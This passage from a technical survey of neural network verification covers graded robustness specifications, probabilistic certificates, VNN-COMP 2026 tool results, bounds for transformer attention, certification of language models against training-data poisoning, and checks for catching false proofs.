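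The certificate uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the difference between two scores can change as the input moves. Suppose the scores are 5, 4.8 and 3, and no difference can change by more than 1 within the region. The second class might overtake the first, but both stay above the third by a margin of at least 4.8 − 3 − 1 = 0.8, so the network can guarantee the pair. If no permitted set has a positive margin, the network abstains.

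Certifying an input takes little more than one forward pass, because the Lipschitz constant is the same for every input. Leino and Fredrikson calculate this constant by multiplying together a bound for each layer. They say the product can be loose enough to make the network abstain unnecessarily. They compute each layer's bound with an iterative method that approaches the true value from below, so the guarantee is deterministic only once the method has converged.

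"Relaxing Local Robustness" reports fewer abstentions and higher certified accuracy than with standard local robustness on EuroSAT, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which have many similar classes. It also reports that networks trained for relaxed top-K robustness mostly grouped classes logically without being given any groups. This supports the idea behind the CIFAR-10 hierarchies better than four images can. For an aircraft controller, the paper's method certified a property in one forward pass, where earlier formal methods had taken hours. The comparison is between different networks, though, and the paper's network was trained to be easy to certify.

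Like Abstract Coherence, relaxed top-K and affinity robustness are defined without reference to the correct answer. Leino and Fredrikson chose this because a deployed network receives unlabelled inputs. The same reason could justify Abstract Coherence at run time, but not in an evaluation on labelled photographs.

### Probabilistic versions

In 2024, Anani and colleagues applied a hierarchy of labels to image segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. Their method gives a pixel a coarser label when it cannot certify the finer one. It uses randomized smoothing, which runs the network on many noisy copies of the input and takes a vote on each pixel's label.

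Groups help when no single label has a majority. Suppose a pixel is labelled "road" in 45% of the noisy copies and "sidewalk" in 40%. An ordinary method would abstain, but together the two labels account for 85%. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the standard smoothing formula guarantees that the group keeps its majority under any change to the image of Euclidean length up to about 1.04σ.

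The guarantee holds for the voting procedure, not for the underlying network, and it is probabilistic because the percentages are estimates. Leino and Fredrikson say the procedure needs hundreds of thousands of samples. Segmentation also involves many tests at once. With a million pixels and a 0.1% chance of error for each, up to 1,000 certificates could be wrong on average unless the method corrects for the number of tests.

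Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, grade a network by how often it fails rather than how badly. They assume a probability distribution over the inputs and compute a guaranteed range for the probability of a safe output. To do this, they sample inputs near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, use regression trees to divide the input space along that boundary, and refine the parts in an order based on their probability. For example, if safe parts account for 93% of the probability and unsafe parts for 4%, the probability of a safe output lies between 93% and 96%.

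| Notion | What it guarantees | Method | Type of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety level | The answer stays in a tolerated set | Sound bounds and splitting | Deterministic on CIFAR-10, probabilistic for the robot |
| Cost-sensitive robustness | No costly class beats the correct one | Linear relaxation | Deterministic |
| Relaxed top-K robustness | The top k classes stay the same, for some k up to K | Lipschitz bound | Deterministic |
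| Affinity robustness | The top k classes stay the same and lie in one tolerated set | Lipschitz bound | Deterministic |
| Hierarchical segmentation | A pixel's label stays in a group | Randomized smoothing | Probabilistic |
| Range for the safe probability | Limits on how often the output is safe | Division of the input space | Guaranteed limits on a probability |

Li and colleagues' approach would combine well with a hierarchy of safety levels. If "safe" means "inside level L", their calculation gives a range for each level. An analyst could then report, for example, that the network stays within the strictest level at least 93% of the time and within a tolerated one at least 99% of the time.

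No one appears to have independently replicated the CIFAR-10 or robot experiments as of October 2026. Marzari's thesis includes both experiments with the same numbers. Marzari then argues that provable over-approximations scale poorly and uses sampling instead. One method estimates the ranges of hidden neurons from random inputs and uses the estimates in linear bounds. It certifies radii up to 3.62 times as large as worst-case methods do, with about 99% confidence. Marzari evaluates it on ordinary robustness, so its effect on graded specifications is still unknown.

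### Can a developer weaken the requirement until the network passes?

One objection to graded verification is that a developer whose network fails can add a coarser level and report a success. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the verifier proved 54% of the instances for the exact class, 72% with C₂ included and 90% with C₃. A developer who wanted the network to look safe would choose the last figure and call it 90% verified.

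A developer can increase the number of proofs about as much by choosing a smaller radius as by adding a coarser level. Reducing the radius from 2/255 to 1/255 raises the number of exact-class proofs from 27 to 46, a gain of 19. Keeping the radius at 2/255 and adding the coarsest grouping gains 18. Readers accept results at a small radius because the radius is reported with them, and they can accept results at a coarse level if the level is reported too.

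The developer should fix the levels in advance and report the results for all of them together. A report of "54% exact, 72% within a category, 90% within animals or vehicles" still gives the ordinary result, 54%, to readers who reject the coarser levels. It also shows, as a single verdict would not, that most of the instances not proven at the exact level do not involve confusing an animal with a vehicle.

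Even when a developer reports results at every level, somebody has to decide in advance which level the application requires and treat a failure at that level as a failure. If a robot needs to tell a dog from a horse, the 90% figure for the coarser level is irrelevant.

The problem could become worse if software chooses the levels. Marzari and colleagues suggest learning hierarchies from data to save manual work, and Leino and Fredrikson mention grouping classes that look alike. Networks tend to confuse such classes, so a hierarchy learned this way would tolerate the mistakes the network is most likely to make. For example, it could group an edible mushroom with a poisonous one that looks nearly identical, although they belong in different levels.

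## What current tools can verify and how far to trust them

Each safety level is an ordinary query, so the levels an analyst can prove depend on how well existing tools solve such queries. The annual VNN-COMP competition measures this. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that α,β-CROWN, the winning tool in Lisbon in July 2026, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Solving a problem means either proving or refuting the property, and 1,182 of these results were refutations.

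### The 2026 competition

Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, which averages 141 seconds. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost, and ten of the thirteen entrants chose one with a single graphics processor. A correct proof or counterexample scores 10 points, an incorrect answer loses 150, and an undecided problem scores nothing.

For most problems, nobody knows the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a working counterexample. A correct "proven" scores 10 points and a refuted one loses 150, so if every false proof were refuted, guessing "proven" would raise a tool's expected score only when the guess had more than a 93.75% chance of being right. But a false proof that nobody refutes also scores 10 points.

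| Tool | Main method | Problems solved | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds, branch and bound | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | Linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets, branch and bound | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes, branch and bound | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | Bounds combined with methods from logic solvers | 2,637 | 94 |
| Bright | Linear bounds, branch and bound | 2,048 | 0 |
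| NNV | Star sets | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | Zonotopes, splitting | 1,776 | 1 |
| n2v | Star sets | 1,677 | 0 |
| ACT | Abstract execution, branch and bound | 1,558 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | Counterexample search, then linear bounds without splitting | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | Star sets | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | Sampling and optimisation | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | Intervals, input splitting | 254 | 955 |

These counts partly reflect how many benchmarks each team entered. For example, Bright, which supports only ReLU networks with fully connected and convolutional layers, entered 11 of the 24. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the main-track benchmarks, which may have helped its tool, although the tool also won in 2025 against fewer competitors. Kaulen and colleagues ranked NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third that year, under nearly the same rules.

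SuperSimple, built as a baseline, solved 46% of the problems without splitting any of them, so many of the competition's problems don't need branch and bound. Vibecheck's developers wrote it over two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. It came second overall and received no penalties.

### Why parameter count misleads

The next table shows α,β-CROWN's results on eight benchmarks, in order of network size. ACAS Xu is the aircraft controller from the earlier sections.

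| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Proven | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC, stability of a controller | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| safeNLP, sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
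| cGAN, image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| VGG-16, image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, yet α,β-CROWN proved every property of VGG-16 and left more than a third of the transformer properties undecided. This is partly because a single fully connected layer holds about 103 million of VGG-16's parameters, and a layer of weighted sums takes memory and time but does not loosen linear bounds.

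The input region matters more. Some of the VGG-16 properties let only one pixel change. A pixel affects nine positions in each of the first layer's 64 channels, so at most 576 of that layer's 3.2 million neurons can change. Later layers spread the effect, but if it stays small, few ReLUs become unstable. Other VGG-16 properties let all 150,528 colour values vary, and the radius determines how hard they are to verify. With only 18 properties, the perfect score is weak evidence about VGG-16 in general.

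The image generators show the same effect. They have up to 68 million parameters, but their properties vary only five numbers, which describe the distance to a vehicle and its surroundings.

The LSNC network has just 275 parameters and six inputs, but PyRAT and NNV could not prove any of its properties. The properties are hard to prove because they cover large ring-shaped regions of a controller's states instead of small boxes. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks. These networks round weights or intermediate values to −1 or 1, and linear bounds are very loose around a function that jumps.

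The solved rates also depend on how the proposers chose the problems. For CIFAR-100, they removed the images that plain CROWN could verify and kept some with known counterexamples. The 80% solved rate therefore applies to difficult cases, and α,β-CROWN would settle a larger share of ordinary test images.

Progress is easier to see on a fixed problem such as ACAS Xu. Its original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances within the limit of 116 seconds per instance.

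### Transformers

The vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers and three attention heads, and they classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their designers kept them small because attention is hard to bound. The smallest version of GPT-2, from 2019, has about 124 million parameters, some 1,600 times as many as these models.

Attention computes a weighted average of values vᵢ. The weights come from a softmax, so each is proportional to e^(sᵢ) for some score sᵢ. Suppose the values are fixed and the verifier has a range for each score. Bounding each weight separately ignores that the weights add up to 1. With values 1, 2 and 6 and scores between 0 and 1, no weight can exceed 0.576, so this method gives an upper bound of (1 + 2 + 6) × 0.576 ≈ 5.19 on the average.

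The exact maximum is easy to find. If every score except sᵢ is held fixed and t = e^(sᵢ), the average has the form (A + vᵢt)/(B + t), which is monotonic in t. A maximum therefore occurs with every score at one end of its range. Each score is at the upper end if its value vᵢ is above the average and at the lower end if vᵢ is below it. A verifier that sorts the n values therefore needs to try only about n combinations instead of 2ⁿ. In the example, the best choice raises only the score of the value 6, which gives an average of (1 + 2 + 6e)/(2 + e) ≈ 4.09.

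*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) builds a transformer verifier on exact optimisation of the softmax. The exact bound removes only one source of slack, because the verifier must still approximate the products of weights and values.

### Language models

Text causes further problems. Most points in a box around a word's numerical representation correspond to no word. A language model also generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If the bounds allow two tokens at every step, there are over a million possible continuations after 20 steps.

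Recent work on language models has therefore proved narrower guarantees. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) considers an attacker who tampers with training data. For certificates of this type, the developer trains many models on separate parts of the data and has them vote, so that each poisoned example can change only one vote. Suppose that 60 of 100 models choose "Add" as the next token, 30 choose "Pipette", 2 choose a harmful token and the rest choose other tokens. An attacker who controls 14 votes cannot change the winner, since "Add" would still lead "Pipette" by 46 to 44. Even an attacker who controls 28 cannot make the harmful token win, since "Add" would still lead it by 32 to 30. The paper extends guarantees against particular harmful outputs from single tokens to phrases and conversations. These guarantees do not cover changes to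 the prompt.

*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) studies random rewordings of a prompt that keep its meaning. It finds that these rewordings shift the average output of a model's components, and it corrects for the shift without retraining. The correction lets the method certify the model's answer on a larger share of examples. The guarantee covers random rewordings, so an attacker might still find a rare one that changes the answer. The method does not yet extend to long texts.

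*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies model checking, an established method for examining a system's possible runs, to generated text. PCTL is a logic for statements such as "with probability at least 0.99, no forbidden word appears in the next ten steps". A check that starts from a single prompt covers the randomness of the model's sampling but not other prompts.

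Ladner and colleagues also cite ZonoGPT, which the NeuralSAT team proposed in 2026 as an abstract domain for large GPT models. None of the competition benchmarks they describe contains a model that generates text.

The closest benchmark is safeNLP, which makes the usual compromise of verifying a small classifier that runs on a language model's output, not the language model itself. One of its datasets contains people asking a chatbot whether it is human, and the other contains medical queries. The designers generated variants of each sentence by changing characters, changing words or rephrasing it. A language model turned each variant into a list of 30 numbers, and the designers drew the smallest box around the results. The property to verify is that the classifier, which has 128 hidden neurons, gives the same answer everywhere in the box.

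Both α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 1,080 of these problems and refuted 662 of them. But the proofs don't cover the language model that produces the 30 numbers. A new paraphrase might land outside the box, where the proofs guarantee nothing. A counterexample inside the box might also be a list of numbers that no sentence produces, so a refutation doesn't show that a user could trigger the failure.

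### Controllers in a feedback loop

A controller's output changes the machine's state, which becomes the controller's next input. A verifier that computes the reachable set one step at a time therefore carries the over-approximation error from each step into every later one.

Suppose a system's state changes from x to 1.5x + u at each step, and a network computes the correction u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals −x. The next state is then 0.5x, so if x starts between −1 and 1, it is within 0.001 of zero after ten steps.

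Interval arithmetic puts 1.5x in [−1.5, 1.5] and u in [−1, 1], and adds the two. The computed range grows 2.5 times wider at every step and reaches about ±9,500 after ten steps. Zonotopes track how u depends on x, but each of the two unstable ReLUs adds an error of up to a quarter of the current limit on |x|. The new limit is therefore half the old one plus two quarters of it, so it stays at 1. This proves that the state never leaves [−1, 1] but not that it approaches zero. Splitting the initial range at x = 0 makes both ReLUs stable and gives the exact result.

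Real systems are harder to verify because their motion follows nonlinear differential equations, whose solutions the verifier also has to enclose. In ARCH-COMP 2026, a friendly competition for tools that verify such systems, researchers applied four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) to 12 benchmarks.

An analyst can prove a property of a single step instead of following the system through time. In the LSNC benchmark, a second function V assigns a number to each state, roughly its distance from the target. If V decreases at every step from every state in a suitable region, the system can't leave the region however long it runs. The verifier treats the controller, the dynamics and V as one network and makes one query per region. This requires a suitable V, which researchers find by training it together with the controller.

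### Training networks to be verifiable

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. The simplest method uses interval bounds. For each training image, it computes a range for each class's score over a box around the image, then trains on the lowest score for the correct class and the highest for every other class instead of the ordinary scores. This favours weights that keep the intervals narrow. MTL-IBP, a more recent method, trains on a weighted average of the loss from these bounds and the loss on the worst perturbed image that a search can find.

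Ladner and colleagues report certified accuracy for six networks trained with MTL-IBP. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved, within 1,000 seconds, that the classification doesn't change within radius ε.

| Dataset and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
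| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers exceed 95% accuracy, so even at the smaller radius these networks make about three times as many mistakes on unperturbed images. At 8/255 they get more than 40% of images wrong. A user has to decide whether a guarantee about small perturbations is worth that many extra errors.

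The timeouts leave it uncertain which network is more robust. At 2/255 the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but its true robust accuracy could lie anywhere from 60.28%, if none of the timed-out inputs are robust, to 74.61%, if all of them are. For the standard network the range is 66.04% to 72.62%. The wide network may be the more robust of the two, even though α,β-CROWN can't establish this in time.

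A graded specification might recover some of the lost accuracy, because training would need to keep the bounds tight only between groups of classes. Cost-sensitive training, described earlier, already works on this principle.

### Probabilistic guarantees

Where proofs are infeasible, random sampling can still give a guarantee about typical inputs. NNV and n2v include a method for this based on conformal prediction, which works for a network of any size because it only requires running the network.

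The idea behind it is simple. Draw n inputs at random and record the margin by which each answer stays within the required level. If another input comes from the same distribution, each of the n + 1 margins has the same chance of being the smallest. The probability that the new margin falls below all the others is therefore at most 1/(n + 1), or 0.01% for 9,999 samples. (This is an average over possible samples, so an unlucky sample can be worse.)

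A guarantee based on random sampling covers only inputs drawn from the same distribution. Suppose a network fails only when 30 particular pixels are all in the brighter half of their ranges. About one in a billion random images from the box meets that condition, so sampling would almost certainly miss the failure, but an attacker could construct such an image deliberately.

SoundnessBench, a competition benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples, shows that even a guided search can miss failures. SuperSimple, which searches by following the network's gradient towards a wrong answer, found no counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found them for 45 of the 60 problems.

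SobolBox reports "proven" when sampling and optimisation find no violation. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound. The competition awards the same 10 points for a probabilistic result as for a proof, and its published counts don't separate the two. A reader who needs a proof should therefore check which method produced each result.

### Counterexamples that depend on rounding

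Two computers that run the same network on the same counterexample can produce different outputs. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is rounded away, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. Graphics processors and ordinary processors often add the terms of a weighted sum in different orders, so an input whose two highest scores nearly tie can be a counterexample on one machine and not on another.

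Earlier competitions dealt with this by accepting counterexamples that violated the stated conditions by a small tolerance. This changes the question, so two tools could give opposite answers and both be marked correct. Suppose the query is to find an input to the four-output network with y₂ ≤ −5 × 10⁻⁷. The score y₂ is never negative, so a verifier can correctly prove that no such input exists. But with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the input (0, 0), where y₂ = 0, counts as a counterexample.

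In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the stated region, and they recomputed its output with one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program for running networks. If the recomputed output missed the condition by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still got its points, but the counterexample couldn't be used to penalise another tool's proof.

Contradictory answers can therefore still both score, and the published results contain at least one case. On an adaptive cruise control benchmark with 50 problems, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 counterexamples. At least one problem must have both a proof and a counterexample, yet no tool received a penalty. α,β-CROWN would have lost 150 points if the counterexample had been exact, so the counterexample presumably met the condition only within the tolerance.

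Two tools can disagree in this way without either having a bug. A change in the number of wrong answers when the tolerance changes mainly shows how many problems lie close to the boundary. A property that holds by less than the rounding error is of little use for a deployed network. An analyst can avoid the issue by requiring a margin larger than the rounding error, for instance that the best score in the level exceeds every outside score by at least 0.001.

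Rounding errors inside the verifier can also make a bound slightly too tight. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness when the tool runs on an ordinary processor. They entered it in the 2026 competition on a machine with a graphics processor, so the claim may not cover all of its results there.

### How to catch a false proof

A verifier is a large program and can contain bugs. Agate received 955 penalties, mostly because of a last-minute error in the code that writes out counterexamples, which its developer has since fixed. The other penalty counts are hard to interpret because the competition counts false answers together with missing or invalid counterexamples. Of NeuralSAT's 94 penalties, 86 came from safeNLP, where it reported 573 valid counterexamples and the leading tools reported 662. The difference of 89 is close to the 86 penalties, so most of those penalties were probably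 for real violations with badly reported counterexamples.

False proofs are more dangerous and harder to notice. ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties of the vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. Nobody has refuted any of ACT's proofs, but the benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they could find a counterexample, so there was little chance of catching a mistake. On a different benchmark, ACT received penalties on seven of the eight problems that have counterexamples. Until someone confirms ACT's transformer result, 123 is the safer figure for how many of those 200 properties current tools can prove.

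Benchmarks with known answers are a better test. SAT ReLU encodes 100 logical formulas as networks, much as the hardness proof described earlier does, and half of the formulas have a solution. The tools α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright got all 100 right. In 2025 every SoundnessBench problem had a hidden counterexample, so any claimed proof pointed to a bug. The 2026 version also contains true properties, and five tools each proved 14 of them.

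These tests use simple layers, so they would not reveal an error in how a tool handles attention. They also don't cover the query for a level such as Mammals, which combines several comparisons, unlike a typical robustness query. Before relying on a tool for graded specifications, an analyst should try it on small networks where the answers to such queries are known.

Users can also test a verifier on their own network by running the network on random inputs from the region and comparing every neuron's value with the computed bounds. A value clearly outside its bounds reveals an error. ACT includes this kind of check.

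The most convincing evidence would be a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. For the earlier network with scores x, 1 − x and 0.4, adding the two conditions a counterexample must meet gave a contradiction. The certificate is the instruction to add them, which a checker can follow in exact fractions without knowing how the verifier found it.

For a proof by branch and bound, the certificate lists the splits and gives such a combination for each part. The checker confirms that the parts cover the whole region and that each combination leads to a contradiction. The main obstacle is the certificate's size. At one kilobyte per part, a certificate for the 142 million parts that α,β-CROWN once needed for the lsnc benchmark would take up 142 gigabytes. Several groups have built verifiers that produce certificates. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring certificates in the competition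 as a longer-term goal.

### A correct proof of the wrong property

A certificate cannot show that the analyst chose the right property to verify. The MetaRoom benchmark, for example, concerns a robot's camera that moves slightly while looking at an object. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 properties, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Even if the proofs are sound, they provide almost no assurance about a robot that drives around a room.

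The LSNC benchmark models the flying robot's dynamics with a small neural network trained to imitate the usual equations. A proof of stability applies to this learned model. To extend the proof to the original equations, someone has to bound the difference between the two and show that the proof still holds despite it.

Simple mistakes can have the same effect. Many image networks take pixel values that have been shifted and rescaled. If the specification uses the original values, the verifier examines a region that contains none of the intended images. If an input's lower bound exceeds its upper bound, the region is empty and every property holds.

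An analyst can catch many of these errors by running the original image through the same preprocessing and checking that it lies in the region and gets the expected answer. It also helps to write a query that should fail. For each level of a graded specification, the analyst can choose an input on which the network is known to violate that level, and check that the verifier refutes the level when the region includes that input.
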